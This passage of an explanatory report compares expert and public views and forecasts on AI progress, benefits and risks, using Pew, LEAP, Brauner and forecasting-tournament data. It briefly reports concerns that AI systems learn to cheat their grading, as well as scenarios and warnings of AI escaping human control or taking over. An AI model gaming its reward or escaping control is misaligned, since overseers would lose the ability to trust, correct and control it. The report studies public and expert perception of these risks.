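| Loakman and Lin, 2025 | Effect on society in the long term, such as ten years | 33% | 10% | 23 points |
| Forecasting Research Institute, spring 2026 | Effect on the United States over 20 years | 57.5% | 42% | 15.5 points |

The gap between experts and the public runs in the same direction each time, but its size varies. It is smallest on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel because the public members are unusually hopeful. They had been especially engaged participants in earlier research, so they probably take more interest in technology than the average American, and weighting cannot correct for that. Some had also been answering long questionnaires about AI since summer 2025. A change in national mood probably does not explain their hopefulness, since Americans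 grew more pessimistic about AI between 2024 and 2026.

Both groups were gloomier in Loakman and Lin's survey, where 83% of the public and 46% of practitioners called AI's current effect on society negative. More than half of the public saw no net benefit in any of the areas listed, which included healthcare and research. Both groups were self-selected, recruited through university mailing lists, social media, industry contacts and a website where people fill in one another's surveys. Most respondents were European, and 30% of the public respondents worked in technology. Angry people may also be more likely than contented people to answer a survey about AI on Reddit. With only 76 practitioners, the margin of error would be about 11 points even in a random sample, so the 33% figure is rough. The difference between the two groups survives these problems because the researchers recruited both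 in the same ways.

### How each group weighs benefits against risks

A person can dislike AI because they see more danger in it than others do, or because the same danger bothers them more. Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025) tried to separate these two reasons in *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*. They surveyed 1,100 German adults, recruited to match the population on age, sex, social status and region, and 119 academics who work on AI, about two thirds of them in Germany. They recruited the academics through their own contacts and from lists of conference authors, who could pass the invitation on. The academics' expertise varied widely. Eleven claimed only basic knowledge of AI, and the median academic had five years of experience.

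Each participant judged 15 scenarios, drawn at random from 71, about what AI might do within ten years. The scenarios ranged from serving as a conversation partner in elderly care to destroying humanity. Participants rated how likely each scenario was, how risky it was for them personally, how useful it was, and whether it would be good or bad overall. The researchers converted the six-point ratings to a scale from −100 to +100.

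| Average over all scenarios | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | +25 | +13 |
| Risk | +19 | +35 |
| Benefit | +15 | −5 |
| Overall value | −4 | −20 |

German academics were slightly negative overall, though so close to zero that the difference could be chance. They were less enthusiastic than one might expect from Pew's figures, perhaps because the list contains many unpleasant scenarios.

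Brauner and colleagues then used regression, a method for finding the formula that best predicts one quantity from others. They averaged each person's ratings and looked for the combination of risk and benefit that came closest to that person's overall value rating. The formulas were:

Experts: value = −10.1 + 0.623 × benefit − 0.195 × risk

Public: value = −3.6 + 0.703 × benefit − 0.361 × risk

The numbers in front of benefit and risk are weights. If one academic rates AI ten points riskier than another, the formula lowers the predicted value by about two points. For members of the public, the same difference lowers it by 3.6 points. The benefit weight divided by the risk weight is 3.19 for experts and 1.95 for the public. This is the basis for the claim that experts weigh benefit about three times as heavily as risk and the public about twice as heavily.

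The ratio for experts is imprecise because the sample had only 119 academics. The true weight of risk could plausibly lie between 0.08 and 0.31, so the ratio could be as low as two, which is the public's figure, or as high as eight.

Practically the whole gap in overall value between the public and experts comes from how much risk and benefit they see in AI, not from how they weigh the two. If members of the public kept their own formula but gave AI the experts' average ratings, 15.3 for benefit and 19.3 for risk, their predicted value would be −3.6 + 10.8 − 7.0, or about zero, which is slightly better than the experts' own rating. If experts kept their formula but saw AI as the public does, their value would fall to about −20, the same as the public's. Experts give risk less weight, but their formula starts from a lower point, and the two differences roughly cancel out. If this holds in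 general, telling people to care less about risk would not bring the groups together, but convincing them that AI is useful might.

An appendix to the study casts further doubt on the idea that experts disregard risk. Brauner and colleagues averaged ratings by scenario instead of by person and tested whether riskier scenarios were valued less. Risk had almost the same weight for experts (0.48) as for the public (0.50), so it lowers experts' ratings of a use of AI about as much as it lowers the public's. Across individuals, though, members of the public who saw more risk tended to see less benefit (a correlation of −0.64), while the link was weaker among experts (−0.30). An expert who sees AI in general as risky is therefore not necessarily against it. This is what one would expect if the public relies more on a general feeling about AI and experts judge risks and benefits more separately.

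### The scenarios that the public found likelier

On average, experts thought the scenarios more likely to happen than the public did. But the public gave higher ratings to a group of scenarios that mostly resemble science fiction.

| Within ten years, AI … | Experts' likelihood | Public's likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| destroys humanity | −76 | −20 |
| has its own consciousness | −52 | −11 |
| considers humans as a threat | −47 | −12 |
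| escapes human control | −24 | +18 |
| leads to personal loneliness | −22 | +26 |
| is more intelligent than humans | −6 | +18 |
| destroys many jobs | +57 | +46 |
| improves our health | +69 | +20 |
| creates many jobs | +16 | −31 |
| is humorous | +44 | −18 |

The public rated the destruction of humanity as unlikely (−20, which is on the "will not happen" side of the scale), but less unlikely than the experts did.

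Some of that difference may come from how people fill in a questionnaire. Participants who are unsure, or who tick boxes at random, pull a group's average towards zero, and the public's averages lie closer together than the experts'. The public also gave the destruction of humanity an overall value of −43, less negative than the −66 they gave to criminals misusing AI. They can hardly have meant that criminal misuse is worse, so many respondents must have chosen a moderate answer for an outcome they found hard to take seriously, or rated it less negatively because they doubted it would happen.

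However, uncertainty cannot explain the public's answers on human control. Random answers move an average towards the middle of the scale but not past it, and the public's average was on the opposite side of the middle from the experts'. The 42-point gap is also too large to be chance, even though each expert figure has a margin of error of around 25 points because only about 25 academics rated each scenario. German adults seem to think it more likely than not that humans will lose control of AI within ten years, while academics think it unlikely.

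Pew found a similar pattern in the United States. Four in ten adults thought AI would be able to think for itself within 20 years, while 48% of the experts called this unlikely. Loakman and Lin, however, found that the public doubted more strongly than practitioners that AI can think or be conscious. Their question was mainly about what AI can do now, and their respondents were self-selected, and many may have been rejecting claims made for today's chatbots.

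### How much AI will do, and how soon

Brauner's participants rated likelihood on a scale whose points had no fixed meaning. LEAP's members forecast quantities that can be checked later, such as percentages of work hours or car journeys. When Murphy and colleagues described the panel in November 2025, it had 339 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. Members see past figures before they answer and can win prizes for accuracy. The median time spent on each survey was 44 minutes for experts, 29 for the public and 90 for superforecasters.

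One question was what share of American work hours people would do with the help of generative AI in 2030. The median expert said 18% and the median member of the public 10%. Both groups started from a figure of 2%, taken from an early draft of a study whose later version gives about 4% for November 2024. The groups' forecasts overlap a good deal. A quarter of the experts gave 9% or less, below the public median. If one expert and one member of the public were picked at random, the expert would have the higher forecast about 65% of the time, ignoring ties, compared with 50% if the groups did not differ.

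The public also expected slower growth in self-driving taxis. The median expert forecast that they would provide 20% of American ride-hailing trips in 2030, up from 0.27% in late 2024. The public forecast 12%, and superforecasters, the people with the best forecasting record, forecast 8%. Across 68 forecasts whose answers clearly imply more or less AI progress, the public expected less progress than experts in 71% of cases and more in 21%, with no clear difference in the rest. Lack of effort does not seem to explain the gap, because members of the public who had forecast well in earlier studies were no closer to the experts than those who had forecast badly.

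In forecasts about medicines, the gap between the public and experts changes with the time horizon. The public expected drugs discovered with AI to make up 2.5% of the sales of newly approved drugs in 2027, while experts expected 1.6%. For 2040, the public said 15% and experts 25%. The experts' forecast grows about sixteenfold in 13 years and the public's sixfold. This fits research on exponential growth, which finds that most people extend a rising series too slowly. It doesn't prove that the public is wrong, because superforecasters said 45% and the three forecasts cannot all be right.

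The panel also rated AI's overall importance on the Technological Richter Scale, devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. The scale measures how much a technology changes society, for better or worse, and like the earthquake scale it goes up by large steps. Level 7 is a "technology of the decade", such as credit cards, level 8 a "technology of the century", such as electricity, and level 9 a "technology of the millennium". Level 10 is comparable to the rise of humans. Panellists estimated the probability that AI would reach each level by 2040, first in summer 2025 and again between 20 April and 11 May 2026.

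| Average expected level by 2040 | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The table covers only people who answered both times, so changes in who took part can't explain the results. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the share of experts who considered "technology of the century" the most likely level rose from 38% to 53%. Superforecasters moved most and almost caught up with the experts, while the public barely moved. The gap between experts and the public therefore grew from 0.68 to 0.81 levels in nine months. The public may have noticed less of AI's progress in that period, or may have noticed it and doubted that it would change society much. The averages are consistent with either explanation.

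One LEAP question gave the opposite result. Panellists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid progress and forecast what share of the panel would choose each at the end of 2030. The public expected 26% to choose rapid progress, and experts expected 23%. This difference may mean little, because someone with no idea would answer 33% for each, so guessing would raise the public's figure.

*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey*, a forum post from November 2025, argues that the survey's "slow" scenario already assumed a lot of progress, with AI able to do about half of all freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person eight hours and write a song as good as a major record label's. The post adds that anyone who expected AI to stagnate could not say so, and that calling such an advanced scenario "slow" may have led people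 to raise their other forecasts. One of the institute's researchers replied that panellists only had to choose the closest match, and that some of them thought AI had already reached the slow scenario.

Later progress has weakened the critic's claim that the scenario is extreme. By May 2026, the best AI model on one test could complete programming tasks that take a person about three hours, with 80% reliability. The criticism of the question's design still holds, because a question without a low option cannot show how many people expect little progress. The critic was also among the readers whose objections led the institute to stop reporting forecast shares as probabilities by 2 December 2025.

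### Slower progress, worse results

Compared with experts, members of the public expect AI to advance more slowly and to benefit people less. These beliefs are consistent because many harms require much less capability than the benefits do. A chatbot too unreliable to help a doctor can still write a thousand fake reviews. Someone who expects AI to stay at about that level will foresee plenty of fraud and few cures, and will reasonably think the country will be worse off.

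The largest gap in Pew's survey also suggests that the public's pessimism comes less from seeing dangers that experts overlook than from doubting the benefits. Experts and the public were 57 points apart on whether AI would make people more productive, but only 15 points apart on whether it would cause major harm. LEAP asked its panellists in spring 2026 how AI would affect people's abilities, and the two groups agreed about the harm but not the benefit, as they did on elections and news. Among experts, 73% thought AI would make people better at solving problems, compared with 49% of the public, while 68% of experts and 67% of the public expected people to get worse at forming meaningful relationships.

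The public expects slower progress than experts do when forecasts are concrete, such as the share of taxi journeys without a driver, but not when the question is about AGI and the term is left undefined. In the 2023 AIMS survey, Americans who gave a date expected AGI in two years at the median, far sooner than almost any group of researchers. In Germany, the public was more inclined than academics to believe that AI would soon outsmart humans or escape their control. A person can hold both views, expecting to drive to work for decades while suspecting that a dangerous AI is emerging somewhere.

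The LEAP results on speed also come from people who volunteered for long surveys, and no one has asked a random sample of Americans the same detailed questions. Such a sample would include more people who have never used a chatbot, and they might give lower forecasts than LEAP's volunteers or just guess.

### How widely experts disagree

These comparisons reduce expert opinion to a single median or percentage, which hides how much experts differ from one another. In Grace and colleagues' 2023 survey, AI researchers gave even odds that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047, and a 10% chance that this would happen by 2027. Over the previous year, the date for even odds had moved from 2060 to 2047, and the date for automating every occupation had moved from 2164 to 2116. Because the forecasts are three years old and were already changing quickly, they better reflect opinion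 just after ChatGPT appeared than what researchers think today.

The researchers disagreed about danger too. Their median estimate of the probability of an extremely bad long-run outcome, such as human extinction, was 5%, but the mean was 9% because a minority gave much higher figures. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* describes how headlines in January 2024 turned these answers into the claim that researchers saw a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. That single figure doesn't show how much the answers varied: many researchers put the chance near zero, while about 38% put it at 10% or more. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* has since recommended that charts of such surveys show the range covering the middle half of individual answers.

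Researchers disagreed about whether faster AI progress would be welcome. Asked which speed over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, 35% chose slower progress, 27% the current speed and 39% faster progress.

The LEAP panel's forecasts are more recent but just as spread out. In spring 2026, the median expert put the chance of AGI before 2100 at 80%. Assuming it arrives by then, the median expert gave a 25% chance that it does so by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters gave 2047 instead of 2050 as the 50% date. Without that assumption, the experts' chances fall to 20%, 40% and 60%, and reach 50% around 2057. Murphy and colleagues calculated that about half of the variation in the panel's forecasts comes from differences between experts and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty.

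Profession does not seem to explain why experts disagree about when AGI will arrive. One computer scientist may expect it in 2035 and another in 2080, and the panel shows no pattern of sceptical economists and enthusiastic company staff. Murphy and colleagues made 408 comparisons between pairs of professions and found a statistically significant difference in 32 of them, about 8%, when chance alone would produce about 5%. The groups were small, so the comparisons may have missed modest differences.

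Murphy and colleagues collected public predictions by the heads of AI companies, which are roughly 15 to 25 years earlier than LEAP's median. In January 2025, Dario Amodei of Anthropic expected AI to be better than almost all humans at almost everything by 2026 or 2027, and Sam Altman of OpenAI thought AGI would probably arrive before Donald Trump's second term ends in January 2029. In August 2025, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said it might take five to ten years, possibly nearer five. Elon Musk wrote in December 2024 that AI would almost certainly exceed the intelligence of all humans combined by 2030. The industry employees on LEAP's panel, a quarter of whom worked for five of the largest AI companies, did not share these expectations as a group. Leaders may know more about their unreleased systems than their staff or rivals do, but they also have more to gain from investors who believe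 in them.

Some of the starkest warnings come from people who study how to make AI safe. Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training AI systems on human feedback, said at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026 that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". According to Forbes Australia's *'Sock puppets'* (2026), the concern is that training rewards AI systems for scoring well instead of helping people, and that the systems are learning to cheat the grading. Superforecasters have been much less alarmed. In a 2022 tournament that Grace and colleagues describe, their median probability of AI causing human extinction by 2100 was 0.38%, compared with 3% for AI experts. The tournament took place before ChatGPT was released, and superforecasters have since raised their forecasts of AI's importance.

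| Group | Timing | Danger or overall effect |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, Grace and colleagues, 2023 | Even odds of machines beating humans at every task by 2047, and of fully automating every occupation by 2116 | Median 5% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction |
| LEAP experts, spring 2026 | AGI in 2050, if it arrives before 2100 | 57.5% expect a good effect on the United States |
| LEAP superforecasters, spring 2026 | AGI in 2047, if it arrives before 2100 | 69.8% expect a good effect on the United States |
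| Heads of AI companies, 2024 and 2025 | From 2026 to about 2035 | Views differ |
| Paul Christiano, November 2026 | Possible takeover by 2029 | High risk |

### Which experts the public differs from

Claims that the public disagrees with "the experts" usually refer to people like those in Pew's survey. Those experts are mostly men, they publish technical work, and more than half are hopeful about AI. Americans are more pessimistic than that group, but most are less worried than Christiano, since they rank extinction well below deepfakes and lost privacy. When asked when AGI would arrive, without a definition of the term, the typical American in 2023 gave a date closer to those of AI company heads than to the median researcher's.

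How experts compare with the public depends as much on the choice of study as on the choice of expert. On the LEAP panel, 42% of the public expected AI to have a good effect, compared with 33% of the practitioners in Loakman and Lin's study. These figures don't show that experts are gloomier than the public, because the samples, countries and questions differ too much for a fair comparison. Many comparisons between separate polls of experts and citizens have the same problem. Even within Pew's survey, male and female experts were 27 points apart, a wider gap than the one between experts and the public on LEAP.

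AI researchers tend to underestimate how much their colleagues share the public's fears. In the survey by Grace and colleagues, 55% said that people's concerns about future risks from AI were due largely or almost entirely to misunderstandings of AI research. But between 38% and 51% of researchers in the same survey, depending on the wording of the question, gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction. Unless many researchers also misunderstand AI research, the public's concern has sources other than ignorance.

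## Checking forecasts against what happened

The public members of the LEAP panel expected slower AI progress than the experts did. This was a mistake only if the experts' forecasts were more accurate, and by late 2026 enough of the questions had known answers for a first test.

### FrontierMath

FrontierMath consists of hundreds of unpublished mathematics problems, most of which take specialists hours or days. In summer 2025, LEAP's panellists forecast the highest score any AI model would reach by each of three dates. The best score they were shown was 19%. Murphy and colleagues report the median forecasts. The actual scores come from Epoch AI, the research organisation that runs the test, and from *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) by the writer Benjamin Todd, who is on the panel.

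| Date | Experts' forecast | Public's forecast | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | 31% | 27% | 41% |
| End of 2027 | 55% | 38% | At least 94% |
| End of 2030 | 75% | 50% | At least 94% |

Models had reached 94% by September 2026. The question is about the highest score to date, so the answers for 2027 and 2030 will be at least 94%.

The public's forecasts were further off than the experts' on all three dates, but both groups' forecasts were far too low. For 2027, the public's forecast was at least 56 points too low and the experts' at least 39. The 17-point gap between the two groups is less than a third of the public's error, so treating the experts' forecast as the truth would have badly understated how wrong the public was.

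Panellists also gave a score they thought models had only a 25% chance of beating. For the end of 2030, the median expert's figure was 93%, and models passed that score more than four years early. The public's figure was 65%.

Some panellists with low forecasts argued that the fastest progress was over, and one mathematician doubted that language models would ever excel at complex mathematics. Panellists with high forecasts pointed out that scores on an older test had risen from 7% in 2021 to 90% in 2024, which turned out to be the better guide. In October 2025, Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025) reported that no model had scored above 29% in a single run, but that models together had solved 57% of the problems at least once. If a model can sometimes solve a problem, a later one may well solve it every time.

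### The Riemann hypothesis

Experts and the public sometimes agreed. In August and September 2025, LEAP asked 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public whether AI would solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium Prize Problem. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for each of these famous mathematical problems, and six of the seven were still open. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025), the median expert put the chance at 10% by the end of 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. Superforecasters and the public gave similar answers.

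On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's AI model Claude had proved one of the six, the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns how prime numbers are distributed. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) describes the proof as about 17 million lines of code for Lean, a program that checks every logical step. Two organisations that develop Lean and its library of mathematics endorsed the proof the next day. Alpöge guided the search and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

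The panel's question has not formally been settled. A "yes" requires a credible report from the Clay Institute that someone has found a solution. If people found it with AI's help, a majority of five mathematicians must also agree that the AI's part was original, important and probably indispensable. AIAIAI.FYI's *Clay Institute says Anthropic's Riemann proof is historic but withholds $1 million* (2026) reports that the institute will not award the prize until mathematicians understand the proof and broadly accept it. The question doesn't require an award, but some panellists gave low chances for 2027 and 2030 partly because the prize rules require a wait of at least two years after publication.

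An event that happens can count against a forecaster who gave it a 10% chance, but it does not prove the forecast wrong, since things with a 10% chance happen one time in ten. A common measure of accuracy, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, with 1 for an event that happened and 0 for one that did not, so lower scores are better. If the question resolves as "yes" by the end of 2027, a forecast of 10% scores 0.81, while a forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25. The experts, superforecasters and public gave similar answers, so they would all get similarly poor scores, which would be no reason to think that any of them was better informed.

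Knowledge of mathematics did not necessarily help either. One panellist, a mathematician, wrote that current AI seemed unable to do such creative work. Panellists who gave high chances often cited Demis Hassabis, who had said in January 2025 that Google DeepMind was close to solving a Millennium problem and might manage it within a year and a half. Other panellists dismissed such statements as corporate promotion. The problem Hassabis meant was later identified as Navier–Stokes, which is about the equations of fluid flow. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved it in September 2026, about 20 months after Hassabis spoke, but the AI was OpenAI's, and formal validation could take several years.

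AI researchers outside the panel were even further off. According to Todd, a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 of them gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a problem of this kind.

### Tasks that take people eight hours

METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures the longest software tasks that AI models can complete reliably, judging length by the time a human expert needs. In the spring 2026 survey, LEAP asked when a model would succeed at 80% of tasks that take an expert eight hours. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2037.

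When the survey opened on 20 April, the longest such task was about 1.5 hours. On 8 May, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. The public's median forecast for the end of 2026 was three hours, so a model had passed it before the survey closed. The experts had forecast 3.4 hours and the superforecasters 3.5, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. Todd had forecast six hours and in late October considered this on track.

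None of the three dates for eight-hour tasks has passed, but each implies a rate of improvement. Going from 3.1 hours to eight takes about 1.4 doublings. Reaching eight hours at the end of 2028 would mean the length of task doubles every 23 months or so. The doubling time would be three and a half years for the end of 2030, and eight and a half years for the end of 2037. If models do reach six hours by the end of 2026, the length will have doubled in about eight months, and at that rate they would reach eight hours in spring 2027. All three groups' forecasts would then have been too late, and the public's by a decade.

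People tend to underestimate exponential growth, which would explain the order of the three forecasts. But a single new model caused the jump in May, and progress could slow down. It would have to become many times slower for the public's date to be right.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

A larger set of older forecasts comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 superforecasters and specialists answered questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics between June and October 2022. The organisers rewarded accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had been settled. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability that each group assigned to the AI results that later occurred.

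| AI result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Superforecasters and experts both underestimated AI progress, superforecasters by more. Across all 38 questions, however, superforecasters were about as accurate as experts forecasting in their own fields. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a gap that could easily be due to chance.

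Both groups overestimated progress on climate technology, but the superforecasters came closer. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters had expected $4.50 and the experts $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. The experts expected more progress than the superforecasters on both AI and climate technology, which made them more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate. Their better results on AI may therefore partly reflect general optimism about technology rather than a better understanding of AI.

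The tournament also compared its participants with educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, about the difference between the 50th and 3rd percentiles. This is the clearest evidence that the public is less accurate than specialists, but the score covers all subjects together and does not show how accurate the public was on AI alone.

Individual experts and superforecasters also failed to beat the simple rules of predicting no change or extending the current trend. These rules did well because many questions were about rare events that did not happen or quantities that changed slowly. The "no change" rule would have failed badly on the AI tests, where scores rose quickly. The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, but it still did not beat extending the trend.

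### Scoring forecasts for 2025 and 2026

Epoch AI checked forecasts for the end of 2025 that 421 people had made around the start of that year. The forecasters were self-selected, recruited mainly through social media and an AI newsletter. Most had some professional or academic experience with AI, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030.

| End of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
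|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research, with human experts at 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing faults in software) | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 60% | 73% |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 41% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.6% |

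These enthusiasts were almost exactly right about FrontierMath, while LEAP's experts forecast 31% about half a year later. But the two groups started from different scores for OpenAI's o3 model, since the enthusiasts' survey came to include a score of 24% and LEAP's panellists saw 19%. The enthusiasts also underestimated revenue by almost half and overestimated how much the public would care about AI.

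People in this group who expected human-level machines by 2030 were slightly less accurate than those who expected them later, though the difference could be chance. People who forecast test scores well can still disagree about AGI, because they may disagree about what the scores mean.

Todd compared how well the public, superforecasters, AI experts and company leaders had forecast AI progress over the 18 months to October 2026. He judged that the public and superforecasters had underestimated progress most, AI experts had underestimated it less, and company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. His rule of thumb was that something a company leader expected in six months usually took six to 18 months. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined revenue rate of $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but the companies had reached $100 billion by July.

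This test is less systematic than the tournament. Todd chose which forecasts to compare, and the results support his view, argued in March 2025, that AGI might well arrive by 2030. He is open about his mistakes and may have exaggerated one. He writes that he forecast 32% on FrontierMath for the end of 2026, but LEAP asked about 1 January 2026. If his forecast was for that date, it was nine points too low rather than more than 60. Some of the leaders' boldest predictions also cannot be checked yet, such as Dario Amodei's date of 2026 or 2027, which has another year to run.

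### Why early results favour fast forecasts

A forecast of AI progress by 2030 can be proved too low as soon as models pass it, but it can't be proved too high until 2030. Anyone who forecast a FrontierMath score of 50% for 2030 was already wrong in 2026. If models had got stuck at 45%, a forecast of 90% could not have been proved wrong for another four years. Checking long-range forecasts early will therefore find more underestimates than overestimates, even among forecasters with no bias. Forecasts for dates that have passed avoid this problem. For the end of 2025, two test scores were well above the forecast, one was below it and two were almost exactly as expected.

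The AI results are also not independent, because the same few models set the records in mathematics, programming and computer use. A person who expected those models to be weak was wrong on every test at once, so four missed forecasts may be closer to one mistake than to four.

A small test can also make progress look larger than it is. In late 2025, LEAP's median expert forecast that the best score on a set of hard programming problems would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. According to a comment under the post, the set had only 15 problems, so 33% meant five. Each of the four best earlier models had solved one problem, and together they had solved three different ones. The top score had therefore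 jumped from 7% to 33%, while the number of problems solved by at least one model had risen from three to five.

### Test scores and effects on society

Many of the public's expectations are about jobs, medicine and daily life, for which test scores are a poor guide. RE-Bench tasks, for example, have clear goals and quick feedback, while real AI research involves huge amounts of code and many tasks at once. Most forecasters expected no large effects on economic output or employment by late 2026, and Todd agrees that there have been none. People who doubted that AI would soon change the economy have been right so far, even if they were wrong about mathematics.

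The main exception is AI companies' revenue, which was about twice as high in 2025 as even the enthusiasts had expected. This suggests that many people found the products useful. Todd reports that people used AI for 5.7% of work at the end of 2025, when most forecasters had expected 4%.

Self-driving taxis will provide a clearer test of everyday effects. LEAP's experts expected them to make 7% of American ride-hailing trips in 2027, while the public expected 5% and superforecasters 2%. If the true figure is 3%, the public will have been closer than the experts. The public may therefore be right about how soon AI will matter to most people, even if it is wrong about what AI can do.

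AGI forecasts will take much longer to check. In the 2022 tournament, experts gave a 9% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would say by 2030 that AGI exists, and superforecasters gave 1%. Sarma and colleagues consider it an open question whether researchers' recent, earlier dates reflect new evidence. Forecasters have long tended to place AGI about 15 to 25 years ahead, whatever year they made the forecast.

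### Forecasts of danger

The closest thing to a scored forecast of danger comes from Epoch AI's survey, which asked whether OpenAI would raise its own risk ratings for its models during 2025. The median forecaster gave a 60% chance that the rating for cybersecurity would rise, 65% for models acting autonomously, and 30% for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. All three rose, which gives the forecasts an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 for answering 50% to every question. The forecasters mostly failed to foresee how much models could help people without expertise make such weapons. The ratings are OpenAI's judgement of what its models could do and don't measure actual harm.

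Accuracy on short-term questions did not show whose views on extinction to trust. The Forecasting Research Institute divided the tournament's participants into four groups by accuracy and compared their estimates of long-term risks. The correlations between accuracy and estimated risk were all close to zero. Good forecasters included both people who thought extinction fairly likely and people who thought it very unlikely, so the public's lower accuracy does not show that its fears are either exaggerated or too mild.

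Waiting will not soon show which forecast of extinction from AI is more accurate. The median AI expert in the tournament gave a 3% chance of extinction from AI by 2100, and the superforecasters gave 0.38%. If the risk were the same every year, these forecasts would imply chances of about 0.16% and 0.02% between 2022 and 2026. Both groups would have expected humanity to survive these four years, so its survival is almost no evidence for either forecast, and even less if the danger comes mainly from systems that do not exist yet.

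## What goes with more or less worry: knowledge, use, news and politics

In the 2022 forecasting tournament, participants' accuracy had almost no connection with how likely they thought extinction was. Demographic traits don't predict worry well either. In October 2025, Clearer Thinking, a website that publishes psychological studies, asked Americans how worried they were about 16 possible problems with AI and tried to predict their overall concern from demographic traits. The traits explained 8% of the variation between people. Using them to guess a stranger's score would produce errors only about 4% smaller than guessing the average every time. Being a woman and being spiritual were the only traits that noticeably improved the predictions, and both effects were modest.

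A noticeable gap between groups can explain very little of who worries about AI. In February 2026 the Pew Research Center surveyed a representative panel of 5,119 American adults. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 43% of women and 36% of men expected AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years. If the sample is half women, sex accounts for about 0.5% of the variation in who gave that answer.

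### Knowledge

More than half of the AI researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues blamed public concern about future risks on misunderstandings of their field. Many people do misunderstand how chatbots work. In August 2025 the Searchlight Institute, an American think tank, and the polling firm Tavern Research surveyed 2,301 American adults, weighted to match the population. *How do people think AI works?* (2026), which analyzes their data, reports that 86% knew that chatbots write text and answer questions, but only 28% knew that a chatbot composes its reply by guessing which words should come next. Of the rest, 45% of all respondents thought it looked up the exact answer in a database, 21% thought it followed a script, and 6% thought a person in the background wrote each reply.

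Using chatbots does not seem to teach people how chatbots work. Among regular users, 27% chose the right answer and 44% chose the database answer. About half of both users and non-users knew that chatbots can make things up. People with college degrees did better than others on this question and the one about how AI learns to write.

Correcting such mistakes could make people more or less worried. Learning that a chatbot guesses gives people a new reason to worry if they thought it retrieved checked facts, but it may relieve those who imagined a machine with secret plans.

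People who know more about AI tend to see more benefit in it. *Knowledge, Attitude, Benefits, Risks, Barriers, Professional Impact, and Preparedness of Nursing Students* found a correlation of 0.22 between nursing students' knowledge of AI and the benefits they saw in it, so knowledge explained about 5% of the variation in perceived benefits. It also cites a study by Said and colleagues in which people with more knowledge of AI rated its benefits higher.

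But better-educated and better-informed people can also see more risk. Lee, Chung and colleagues, in *Public Perceptions of ChatGPT* (2024), found that people saw more risk if they were more educated, more interested in politics or better informed about ChatGPT, according to a summary by Brauner and colleagues. In a study of medical chatbots, *LLMs for health* (2026), people with more education scored 0.37 points higher on a scale of perceived risk than people with less. People who had used chatbots scored 0.42 points higher on perceived benefit than people who had only heard of them.

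These results are compatible, because risk and benefit are separate judgements and a well-informed person can rate both highly. A nurse who knows chatbots well may value them for summarising notes and also fear that they will make up a dose. *A double-edged impact of AI literacy*, a study of consumers, found that people's willingness to use AI products depends on both the risks and the social benefits they see. More information could therefore make people both more worried and more hopeful, and a poll that measures only worry would miss the added hope.

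Most studies measure knowledge by asking people how much they know, which partly measures confidence. *Translating AI to the Bedside with Physician Buy-In*, a review of research on doctors, found that 66 of the 76 studies that assessed knowledge of AI relied on self-ratings and 10 tested it. *The anatomy of AI implementation skepticism in Polish healthcare* found no significant correlation between health workers' self-rated knowledge and the obstacles they saw to using AI (the strongest was −0.08). Interviews suggested this was partly because many who claimed to know a lot had only a popular-science understanding. They also suggested that real familiarity replaces vague worries with specific ones, such as error rates and legal liability.

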